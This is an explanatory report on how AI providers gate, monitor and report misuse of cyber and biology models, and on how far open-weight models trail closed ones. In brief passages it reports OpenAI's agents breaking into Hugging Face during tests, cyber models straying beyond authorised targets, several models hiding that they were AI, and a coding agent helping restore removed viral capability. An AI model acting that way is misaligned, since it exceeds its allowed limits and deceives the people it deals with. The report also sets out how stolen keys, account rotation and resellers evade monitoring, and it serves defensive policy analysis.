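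Anthropic and OpenAI have partly swapped approaches since April. Anthropic, which began with a few dozen organisations, now accepts individuals for its strongest model, with safeguards that depend on their tier. OpenAI's programme was broader at first, but the company now reserves reduced refusals on its best models for approved organisations.

GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra that OpenAI trained for vulnerability research, is the most restricted. A select group of Red customers got it first, and by default their API requests must come from approved networks. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during tests in July, OpenAI trained the model to stay within the targets a researcher has authorised. In a test with many tempting but forbidden targets, GPT-6 Cyber went beyond what was authorised in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. The training should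 make accidents rarer, but it would not stop a customer who lied about having permission to attack a target.

GPT-6 Cyber's extra training may matter less than its reduced refusals. OpenAI says the model beats Astra on most cyber tasks, but Riley reports that Irregular, an AI security laboratory, found the two broadly comparable except on long, multistep tasks. If Irregular is right, keeping GPT-6 Cyber from the public would achieve little without strong safeguards on Astra too.

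### What Project Glasswing achieved

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give organisations responsible for important software early access to Mythos Preview. It committed $100 million in usage credits and charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, about three times what it now charges for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. By Anthropic's count, the project began with roughly 50 partners. In June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers to hospitals, power companies and water systems. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

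By early June, the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that Anthropic classed as high-severity or critical. *앤트로픽, AI 보안검증 확대⋯전력망·금융망까지* (정, 2026) reports a total of over 129,000 flaws for April to July, about 33,000 of them high-risk. That is more than 1,000 a day. Even at one hour per flaw, confirming and repairing them all would take one engineer about 70 years.

It is much less clear how many flaws the partners have fixed. In June, the security expert Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none had been fixed, and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details outsiders would need to check its figures. Schneier also disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If other models could find the same flaws, giving Mythos only to selected defenders gained them less time.

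There were some signs of faster repair. Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had included over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Both are large companies with their own engineers. In October Anthropic (2026) said the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that outside experts also see repair as the main bottleneck.

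In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, finding a flaw helps the defender only after someone repairs it. Glasswing is strong evidence that selected defenders with a powerful model can find flaws on a huge scale, but weak evidence that their early start has made most computer users safer. OpenAI's smaller project with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is a more complete example. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla rated high-severity, and Mozilla had released fixes for many of them by early November.

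Anthropic has since moved existing Glasswing members to Specialized Access and begun offering free regular scans to open-source projects. It also started a programme that sends engineers to organisations that run critical infrastructure. If defenders most need help with repair, these engineers may do more good than another model would.

### Managed access to biological tools

Biology has many specialised AI tools that scientists download and run themselves, which makes gating harder. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (NTI, January 2026), Carter and Butchello propose that riskier tools should have stricter access rules, but that the rules should still give scientists with legitimate uses a fair chance of access, even in unusual circumstances.

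The framework has four levels of risk. Developers should release a tool without restrictions only if it is at level 1, which means it has very little potential for misuse. Users of tools at levels 2 to 4 should have to meet legitimacy criteria that get stricter as the risk rises.

The rules also depend on what the user receives. Someone with a tool's code and weights can run it, change it, remove its guardrails and pass on copies, and the developer can never recall the tool. Someone with only the code and training data can rebuild the tool if they have enough skill and computing power. A developer that hosts the tool and offers it through an API keeps control and can watch for misuse, so Carter and Butchello would allow lighter checks on users of hosted tools.

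Google DeepMind already does something similar with AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Anyone can use a hosted version, but only people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights. A few of the experts Carter and Butchello interviewed thought hosting, together with basic checks on users, could also help keep out AI agents. The checks would have to be hard to fool, because several models in Barkan and colleagues' study hid that they were AI.

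Some developers have tried to make downloadable tools safer by removing dangerous material from the training data. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that this safeguard works only if the missing knowledge is hard to restore, and that coding agents are making it easier. They tested the argument on Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences. Its developers had left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants.

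Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used Claude Code to recover some of the missing ability in one weekend in March 2026, for about $760. An expert had earlier needed several weeks for similar work. The agent never refused or questioned the purpose of the work.

That comparison exaggerates the agent's contribution, because Lukosiute and the agent could use a later paper that the expert did not have. The study also had no comparison group without an agent, and the improvement was not statistically significant on viruses the team had set aside for testing. The team thinks the modified model poses little risk, since better public models already exist. The result is still a reason not to rely on filtering alone, particularly because Lukosiute used an ordinary commercial agent and agents have improved since March.

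Coding agents could also help people build new biological models from scratch, though the shortage of good data may be a stronger barrier than the programming. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million, while collecting the protein data behind it cost about $12 billion. They therefore want controlled access to the most dangerous new datasets. They also want trusted access programmes for powerful biological models, and mandatory screening of DNA orders. Finally, they want providers of general agents to check for requests to modify biological tools, which Claude Code let through in their test.

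### A student, a hospital and a stolen account

Suppose a 20-year-old is studying computer security. With an ordinary Claude account, she can review code and learn to fix common flaws, but the safeguards will block many exercises that involve attacking a practice network. She can apply for Defense Access with a paid plan and a passport, and should hear back in about two days. Anthropic says independent researchers and people who report flaws for rewards can qualify, but it does not mention students, so she may have to show work of her own.

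Even if she succeeds, penetration testing falls under Red Team Access, which she cannot get alone. Her university could apply, but it would have to meet the security requirements and could then add only people on the team named in its application, up to a limit of 75. That might suit a research group, but not a course with 200 students. She would do no better at OpenAI, where only 2% of the advanced requests in the August test were completed for Blue users. Refusing her can be defended, since an impostor with a genuine passport could tell the same story, but it also makes it harder for her to gain the skills and certificates that would later help her qualify.

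A small hospital has less trouble getting access. Defense Access covers most operators of critical infrastructure, and a hospital with one IT specialist could describe its work, verify the business and receive a decision within days. The account-security rules are a bigger burden than the application. From 15 December, they require a login method that resists phishing, in which a criminal tricks someone into giving away a password or code.

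The hospital mostly lacks time to act on the results. If an agent found 500 flaws and the specialist could deal with ten a week, the work would take almost a year. The hospital also could not repair flaws in software it had bought from other companies and would have to wait for their patches, so it may gain more from its suppliers' access than from its own.

The hospital could also hire a security firm approved to serve clients. OpenAI offers this kind of access through consultancies and security companies including IBM and Accenture, according to its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to groups including local governments, non-profits and operators of critical infrastructure. But applying does not guarantee a place or funding, according to OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*.

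A thief who takes over an employee's account at an approved penetration testing firm gains the AI capabilities granted to the firm, even if every check on the firm was correct. Stronger safeguards on ordinary accounts make such an account more valuable to criminals.

This explains the limits on the number of users. If each account has an independent 0.1% chance of theft in a year, the chance that an organisation loses at least one is:

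1 − 0.999ⁿ, where *n* is the number of accounts

The chance is about 2.5% with 25 accounts, 7% with 75, and 63% with 1,000, so small teams are safer. The formula assumes that every account is equally well protected, but the higher tiers also have stricter security rules. OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Cyber to approved networks by default, so a stolen key alone should not be enough to use it.

Expiry dates give only limited protection against stolen API keys, the secret codes that connect a program to an account. Until 15 December, Anthropic lets Defense Access customers use these keys if the keys expire within seven days. A thief who steals a seven-day key at a random moment has, on average, three and a half days to use it. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest break-in in the UK AI Security Institute's test took a little over five hours. At that speed, an agent without safeguards could finish about 15 attacks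 in a row before the key expired, and more if several copies ran at once. Defense Access does not remove all safeguards, so a real thief would probably manage fewer.

After an account is stolen, the provider cannot learn much from the name on it. The provider has to notice that the account is being used differently, for instance to attack a company that is not a client of the owner's firm. This is difficult when the owner's job also involves breaking into networks.

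## Monitoring: detecting misuse from what users do

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking hacktivist who spent a month in spring 2026 attacking European political parties, news outlets and think tanks with agents that ran entirely on stolen API keys. The attacker's software switched between keys so that its requests blended in with those of the rightful owners. No check on the owners' identities would have prevented the attacks, so a provider has to examine what its users do to catch someone like this.

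Monitoring can block a request before the model answers, or review activity afterwards. Blocking stops the model from helping, but a classifier has to decide almost instantly, usually from a single conversation. A later review can draw on weeks of activity across many accounts, although by then the user has the answers. A block can also prompt a review. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for risky research on the chikungunya virus. Investigators then found a platform that was giving dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it.

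Providers also monitor for misbehaviour by the agents themselves, which is a different task even when it uses the same records. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey of research, describes real-time monitoring mainly as a way to keep an agent within its permissions and stop it leaking sensitive data. The record of a break-in may look the same whether the user ordered it or the agent did it unprompted, but the user's instructions usually show which happened. The provider should ban the user if the user ordered it, and restrict or retrain the agent if it acted unprompted.

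### From a signal to a consequence

The first sign of misuse can come from automated tools, a company's own staff, outside partners or public information, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*. OpenAI's tools include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains what happens after the first sign of misuse.

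Suppose a user asks an agent to scan a company's network and then to collect its employees' passwords. Software flags the account, and a trained reviewer reads the conversation and those around it, and looks for patterns in the user's behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag if, for example, the user is a penetration tester with the company's permission. The reviewer can also pass the case on for a deeper investigation or decide that the user has broken the rules. A provider might only send a warning for a minor breach. For a serious one, OpenAI closes the account, bans the user's other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. In a few cases OpenAI also tells the police.

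Investigators often have to work out which accounts belong together. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. In another case, Anthropic used shared web hosting to trace about 70 apparently independent news sites to a single account.

Grouping helps because weak evidence adds up. Suppose that one user in a million is malicious, and that a certain kind of request is three times as common from malicious users as from honest ones. A single such request raises the odds of malice to only 3 in a million. If one account makes ten of them, and each is independent evidence, the odds become:

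3¹⁰ ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 0.06

That is a probability of about 1 in 18, high enough to justify a closer look. If the user spreads the ten requests over ten accounts, the probability for each account stays at 3 in a million unless the provider links the accounts.

### Why most flagged users are innocent

Malicious users are so rare that even an accurate detector mostly flags innocent people. Suppose that a provider has 1 billion users, 1,000 of them malicious, and a detector that catches 90% of malicious users and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

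malicious users flagged = 1,000 × 90% = 900

innocent users flagged = 999,999,000 × 0.1% ≈ 1,000,000

The detector flags about 1,000,900 people, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them are malicious. At ten minutes each, reviewing them all would take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 90 people. A large AI company could afford that. It could not reasonably ban everyone the detector flags, because doing so would cut off about 1,100 innocent people for every malicious one. Reviewers also make mistakes, and if they wrongly banned 1% of the innocent people they looked at, about 10,000 people would lose their accounts.

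A provider can improve these numbers by monitoring a smaller group or by requiring a second signal. In the table, the smaller group is 10 million people who use agents for security work, including 900 of the 1,000 malicious users. The second signal is as accurate as the first and independent of it.

| Who is monitored | Signals required | People flagged | Malicious people flagged | Malicious share |
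|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1 billion users | One | 1,000,900 | 900 | 0.09% |
| 10 million security users | One | 10,800 | 810 | 7.5% |
| All 1 billion users | Two | 1,810 | 810 | 45% |
| 10 million security users | Two | 739 | 729 | 99% |

Each improvement lets some malicious users escape. The last row catches 729 of the original 1,000, compared with 900 in the first.

The table also assumes that the two signals are independent, which is optimistic. A penetration tester might trigger one signal by writing attack tools and another by scanning networks, both as part of an honest job. If one in ten of the wrongly flagged people in the first row also triggered the second signal, about 100,000 innocent people would remain, and only 0.8% of the people flagged by both signals would be malicious, instead of 45%. The best second signals are therefore ones that have little to do with the content of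 the work, such as a login from the same network as a batch of banned accounts or a warning from another company.

Anthropic has used both approaches. In the chikungunya case, the application described civilian researchers but placed the work at a military institute. Anthropic investigated further because of this mismatch and the content. It also examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. Although it chose this group for its risk, most of the roughly 35 research projects it found were ordinary civilian science.

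### What companies have found, and how long it took

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including break-ins, propaganda, surveillance, fraud and weapons work. Anthropic found seven of the nine propaganda cases through its own investigations and the other two through tips, one from OpenAI and one from a group that tracks the Russian mercenary company Wagner.

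OpenAI publishes similar accounts. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published that June, described ten cases of deception, propaganda and cyber threats. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covered romance scams and more propaganda. In August 2026 the company banned a group of Russian accounts that promoted a supposed research institute in Israel. Its investigation began with AI-generated social media posts and widened to a website full of copied academic work, according to *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

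Neither company regularly publishes the time between a user's first harmful request and the ban. Anthropic does give the length or pace of some operations:

| Activity | Duration |
|---|---|
| Hacktivist campaign on stolen keys | A month, with access gained to at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Criminals' use of one stolen key for further attacks | About three weeks |
| Bird flu research from an unsupported country | Several weeks and thousands of messages |
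| Attacks on about 30 AI companies | About four days |
| Drafting of a grant application on poxviruses | About an hour |

Detection was too slow to prevent much of this activity. However, the table does not show how quickly Anthropic usually acts, because the company chose its most notable cases, which probably exclude operations it stopped within minutes. The table also omits operations that Anthropic never noticed. Nobody outside the companies can therefore check the 90% catch rate assumed in the base-rate example.

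A ban may not keep someone out for long either. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya platform, the operator returned within days. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that a probably Russian propaganda operation had returned after OpenAI had disrupted it.

Companies can make it harder for an operation to return by warning each other. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that an operation seldom stays on one platform and may use several AI models. For example, a China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 real users in two weeks. A second model suggested replies for the studio's human workers, and a third produced pictures. The instructions to Claude looked like ordinary role play, and no single conversation revealed that the apps advertised their members as human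 and charged for messages. Anthropic shared its findings with the other AI companies and told Apple and Google how the apps had evaded review.

### Finding patterns without reading conversations

Most people would not want a company's staff to read their conversations in search of a few criminals. Anthropic built a system called Clio to study how people use Claude from summaries instead. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which examines how someone might extract private information from such summaries, sets out the main steps:

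1. A model writes a short description of each chat, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details.
2. Software groups similar descriptions together.
3. Clio discards groups with too few chats or users, for instance those with fewer than 50 chats.
4. Another model checks the summary of each remaining group and scores it from 1, if it contains names or locations, to 5, if it contains only general details.

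Several imperfect steps can protect privacy well if they fail independently. If three steps each missed 5% of personal details, only 1 detail in 8,000 would get through all three (0.05³). But if all three missed the same unusual details, 1 in 20 would get through. Anthropic's paper on the system, *Clio* (2024), acknowledges this risk and says the company audits the protections regularly. It also warns that a summary can reveal something sensitive about a whole community without identifying anyone in it.

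Discarding small groups protects individuals, but it also hides lone attackers. Summaries of this kind can help investigators find a widespread campaign, such as a thousand accounts that all write fake reviews. They are a poor way to find one careful person, because a virologist with 20 unusual chats might not appear in them at all.

Some business customers pay for a service that stores none of their data. A hospital or law firm may have good reasons to want this. The provider can still run a classifier on each request as it arrives, but nobody can later connect ten requests made over a month. The chikungunya platform used such a service to hide the content of its users' work, and those users continued to reach Claude this way after the first bans.

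Anthropic plans a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which eligible organisations would store the data in cloud systems they control. It was not yet available as of October 2026. Review can also depend on which cloud service a customer uses. Amazon's Bedrock did not yet support human review of automated flags, so Anthropic limited its Cyber Verification Program there to customers with an exemption from data retention.

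### Reports to the police

In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI had flagged and banned the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for violating its rules. The company had considered telling the police but decided the activity fell short of its threshold. It contacted them after the attack, according to Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). Ground News' *OpenAI says it would've flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's account to police* reports that OpenAI also found that the suspect had opened a second account after the ban.

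OpenAI's threshold for reporting an account is an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. In a letter to the Canadian government that month, OpenAI said it had made its criteria more flexible because someone planning violence may not mention a target, method and date. Under the new criteria, it would have reported the banned account. It also promised to set up a direct contact with Canadian police, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian law clinic.

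These are still largely company policies. According to AppSo (2026), a Chinese technology outlet, US law lets a provider disclose a user's data in an emergency but leaves much of the decision to the company. In Canada, *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, by Owen and Hayes, calls on the government to bring chatbots under a new law on online harm.

OpenAI made more than 200 reports to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about one for every 6 million of its 1.2 billion weekly users. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child safety reports to the US clearing house in the first half of the year. Child abuse images are illegal in themselves, software can recognise known copies, and US law requires companies to report those they find, whereas a threat of violence requires a judgement about what someone is going to do.

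Some published cases appear to be successes, and others are doubtful. A Goldman Sachs analyst in Florida told ChatGPT of plans to kill an ex-girlfriend. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which passed the records to the local sheriff about six days before the arrest. The analyst pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. According to *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic reported a woman who allegedly threatened in a chat to attack a Florida sheriff's office, and deputies arrested her at home. Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* reports that police in South Korea visited a man who had threatened Anthropic's headquarters, but they found nothing dangerous.

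In Brazil, authorities held a farmer for 54 days after OpenAI reported his ChatGPT conversations about killing his son and attacking police officers. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company has not published how many of its reports led to arrests or charges. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to including those numbers.

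Reporting can also discourage people from asking for help. Someone who fears being reported to the police may hide violent thoughts from a therapist or a chatbot, and then nobody can respond to those thoughts. AppSo compares this dilemma to the Tarasoff case, in which a California court ruled in 1976 that therapists have a duty to protect people whom their patients threaten.

The people in all these cases wrote about violence. A thief who uses an agent to break into a bank's network doesn't need to state a motive, so a threshold based on stated threats will miss most of the technical misuse that agents make easier.

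### Identifiers and logs for agents

The victim of a cyberattack may notice it before the AI provider does, but usually cannot tell which provider to contact. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes agent identifiers, which would let a website know that it is dealing with an agent and possibly which one. An identifier would cover everything an agent does, including its use of other companies' services, whereas watermarks apply only to text, images or sound. The paper also proposes real-time monitoring and activity logs.

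Suppose an agent with an identifier starts to probe a bank's loan website. The bank could send the identifier to the provider, which could stop the session and check the log to see what the user had asked for. In South Korea, KB Kookmin Bank could only block the attacker's internet address. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) argues that governments should support standards for identifiers while agents are still at an early stage.

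Developers can easily design an agent to log its own actions, but the logs are hard to review. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that agents work too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring. Other software would have to read most of the logs, and it would face the same base-rate problem as any other detector.

A criminal who runs an open-weight model can leave the identifier off. Websites could treat unlabelled agents with more suspicion, but only if they can distinguish them from people, and several leading models hid that they were AI in Barkan and colleagues' tests. Identifiers would therefore be most useful against people who misuse a commercial service. Logs also put users' privacy at risk, because a record of everything someone's agent does could reveal their health, finances and business plans, and would give considerable power to whoever held it. Chan and colleagues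 outline versions of each measure that collect more or less information, so that governments and companies can weigh these risks against the benefit.

### Harmless-looking parts

Some harmful projects consist almost entirely of ordinary requests. Anthropic banned a user who was buying equipment for Russian government and defence customers in breach of European trade controls. The user asked Claude for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, requests that Anthropic called "individually mundane". The account also held briefings that openly described how to get around the controls, which a more careful buyer would have kept elsewhere.

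Such a buyer could also split the work between companies, as a cloud laboratory's customer might. If someone sent five of the ten suspicious requests in the earlier example to each of two providers, each would see odds of only 243 in a million (3⁵), instead of about 1 in 17. AI companies could detect the pattern by pooling their records, but they usually share details of an operation only after one of them has found it.

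### Acting in time

Monitoring can prevent a particular harm only if:

time to flag + time to review + time to act < time until the harm is complete

Cyberattacks leave little time to respond. In one case in Anthropic's report, an intruder went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. If software flagged the intruder's account after 30 minutes and a reviewer reached it four hours later, the ban would come too late to protect the company.

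An automatic pause would be fast enough, but it would also interrupt everyone the detector wrongly flags. If a provider applied one signal to all 1 billion users, it would interrupt about a million innocent people. Requiring two independent signals and covering only the smaller group of security users would reduce that to about ten. Automatic action is therefore much easier to justify for a small group with access to sensitive abilities than for the general public.

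A ban can still protect later victims even if it comes after the first break-ins. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 organisations in a month. If the break-ins came at a steady pace, a lasting ban after the first week would have prevented about ten of them.

Biological projects usually leave more time to act, because laboratory work takes weeks or months. But a banned user keeps the advice they have already received and can continue the experiments without the model. Someone outside the AI company, such as the user's university, a DNA supplier or the police, then has to intervene. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the attack came eight months after the ban, but OpenAI had not told the people who might have intervened during that time.

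## Models and resellers outside the provider's control

A company can ban someone only from a model that it runs. Know-your-customer rules, capability gating and monitoring need a provider between the user and the model that can check identities, refuse requests and keep records. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a provider, and someone who buys access through a reseller uses another customer's account, so the provider doesn't know who they are.

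Who can apply each control depends on how the user reaches the model:

| | Closed model through a reseller | Open-weight model on a hosting service | Open-weight model on the user's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify the user | Reseller | Host | Nobody |
| Block tasks | Provider | Host | Nobody |
| Monitor use over time | Provider, but with users mixed together | Host | Nobody |
| Withdraw the model | Provider | Host, though the user can go elsewhere | Nobody |

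A downloaded model may still refuse some requests because of its training, but people with the weights can often undo that training easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute. The developer also cannot fix a weakness in copies other people already have.

Hosting companies could carry out all the checks in the middle column, but few rules require them to. In October, Epoch AI ranked the Chinese model GLM-5.3 as the strongest open-weight model for cyber work. Its licence requires a safety review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer it to outside customers, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026).

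### Buying access through a reseller

A reseller opens accounts with a provider and passes its own customers' requests through them. Some resellers are legitimate businesses with contracts, but others rely on fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says three Chinese companies copied Claude's abilities through reseller networks of this kind.

The provider still runs the model, so its classifiers still read every request, but it can no longer tell which requests come from the same person. In the earlier monitoring example, ten suspicious requests from one account justified a closer look, while a single one meant almost nothing. If a reseller spreads the ten at random over 20,000 accounts, the chance that they all arrive from different accounts is:

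(1 − 1/20,000) × (1 − 2/20,000) × … × (1 − 9/20,000) ≈ 99.8%

The provider almost certainly sees ten accounts with one odd request each. Banning any of these accounts barely affects the culprit and may cut off the reseller's honest customers.

A legitimate reseller can solve much of this. Its contract could require it to verify its customers and attach a fixed code to each customer's requests, which would let the provider link that customer's requests without learning their name. A provider cannot impose these terms on resellers it does not know about. It can only keep finding and closing such resellers' accounts, an option that the developer of an open-weight model does not have.

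### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December 2026. Raschka, an AI researcher, counted back to the first day that a publicly available closed model had an overall score at least as high as Kimi's on an index of general ability. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

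The lag looks longer for hacking skills. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October) compares models on a cybersecurity index from Epoch AI, a research group. The top open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) places that score between those of GPT-5.4 from March (157) and two models from April, GPT-5.5 (162) and Claude Mythos Preview (165). By October the best closed models had reached 171.

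The estimates of three months and of six or seven differ partly because they measure the lag at different times. An open model's lag grows by a day each day until a better open model replaces it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and GLM-5.3 was about four to six months behind when its weights came out on 28 August. The two analyses also compare different open models, because Epoch's estimate predates the release of Kimi's weights.

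Measured at release, the gap is about two months for general ability and four to six months for cyber. The difference could mean open-weight developers find hacking skills harder to match, but it could also be noise, since Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores rest on only a few tests. In AISI's own cyber tests, from around July, two older open-weight models lagged by a similar four to seven months. The lag was four or five months on short, single-skill tasks and longer on multi-step simulated attacks.

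The measured lag of open models also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or by accident, so the private figure may better reflect the lag on new problems.

It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, which suggests that it is closing, but Raschka's figures for the lag at release have no obvious trend: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo. All these estimates may understate the true lag, because companies can have stronger models that they have not yet released.

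### The lag as time to prepare

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner proposed in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that the lag be treated as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what criminals will soon be able to do with AI and can strengthen their defences. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had argued more broadly in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that society should reduce the harm from a given AI ability as well as limit its spread.

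Toner's argument depends on the difference between keeping track of the most advanced models and keeping one particular ability away from terrorists. A government can track the most advanced models by watching the few companies with enough computing power to train them. Keeping an ability away from terrorists is harder because the cost of reproducing it falls quickly after someone first achieves it. The government would have to watch more people every year, with more intrusive methods and worse results.

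Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro provide a recent example of such a buffer:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the closed release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 |
| 23 October | Moonshot offers Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model of about equal ability, through its API | 52 |
| 4 November | Moonshot releases the weights | 64 |

The October date comes from *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Moonshot could have refused or monitored customers until 4 November, but after that it could do so only for people who chose to use its servers.

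Sixty-four days is very little time for a small organisation. The hospital in the earlier example, which had 500 flaws and one specialist who could deal with ten a week, would have dealt with about 90 of them. Defenders had longer with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. No open-weight model had matched its cyber score by 16 October, 192 days later. In that time, the hospital would have dealt with about 270 flaws, little more than half.

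However, the buffer can start before the closed release. Toner counts it from when people can clearly foresee an ability, so better forecasts, better tests and delays in releasing open equivalents all lengthen it. If the hospital had started six months before Fable 5.1 came out, it would have had about eight months and fixed around 350 flaws.

Restrictions on closed models cannot keep an ability from criminals for good, as Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, but a delay of a few months can be valuable, though only if defenders use it to repair software. Uren, like some other commentators, thinks the restrictions no longer serve much purpose. He made this case in June, when the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, were urging organisations to prepare for AI-assisted attacks.

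### What private use requires

Users can download a leading model for free, but they have to pay for the hardware to run it. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 GB of memory, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The best gaming graphics cards have about 32 GB, so a user would need seven of them. Kimi K3 is much larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Shen's *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026). Even if each parameter were compressed to half a byte, the model would take up 1.4 terabytes and need about 44 of these cards.

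The need for powerful hardware becomes less of an obstacle with time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best models within a year. A new ability therefore reaches people who can rent or buy powerful hardware after one delay, and runs on home computers after a longer one.

Someone who steals a large model could rent servers to run it instead of buying them. If a suitable server cost $20 an hour (an invented figure), renting it would cost $960 for two days or $14,400 for a month. Renting a hundred for a month would cost $1.44 million, and an order that large might attract the attention of the company that owns them.

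Hosted open-weight models are cheaper still for small jobs. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at their makers' advertised prices, compared with $85 for the closed Claude models it tested. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the cheapest, also made the least progress. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in a harder test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, at around $1,000 each, before users had received the relevant security updates.

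### Does compute matter more than weights?

One view is that open release changes less than it seems to, because even if everyone can download the same model, the people with the most computing power can run the most copies and so do the most with AI. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

The claim is convincing for work that improves with scale. At the Firefox price of $1,000 per attack or search, a criminal with $10,000 could pay for ten attacks, while a software company with $10 million could pay for 10,000 searches of its own code. If the company also fixed the flaws it found, its advantage in compute would be a real defence.

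Compute does much less to prevent harm that needs only one success. Someone who wants to break into a single hospital needs only a few hundred or a few thousand dollars of computing, so it makes little difference that a technology company could afford far more. In biology, laboratory work is likely to hold an attacker back long before the price of running a model does. National shares of compute are also a poor guide to what individuals can do, because a criminal anywhere can rent a server in the United States or steal access to one.

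A small group's access to a model's weights determines whether it can attempt something at all, and the compute it has limits how often it can try and how many targets it can reach.

### The case for open release

Open-weight models have large benefits, whatever their risks. AISI, which worries about their misuse, points out that users can keep their data private, adapt a model to a specialised task and rely on it without fear that a company will change or withdraw it. Some safety research also requires access to the weights.

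Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, argued in early October that the danger had been exaggerated too. Prominent people had warned of disaster if criminals obtained a model like Mythos Preview. In Lambert's view, GLM-5.3 had reached that level, and more than a month after its release there was little public evidence of new kinds of harm. He thought that an accidental release of Mythos's weights in April would have led to more cyberattacks, but that the world would have been more or less "fine".

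By the end of the month, after a wave of reports of critical software flaws, Lambert still largely stood by his earlier argument but was "nervous about it" (*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, 2026). He now expected an expensive, difficult change in how companies maintain software. He also pointed out that finding a flaw is only one stage of an attack. A criminal who can exploit a browser, for example, still has to get victims to visit a harmful website.

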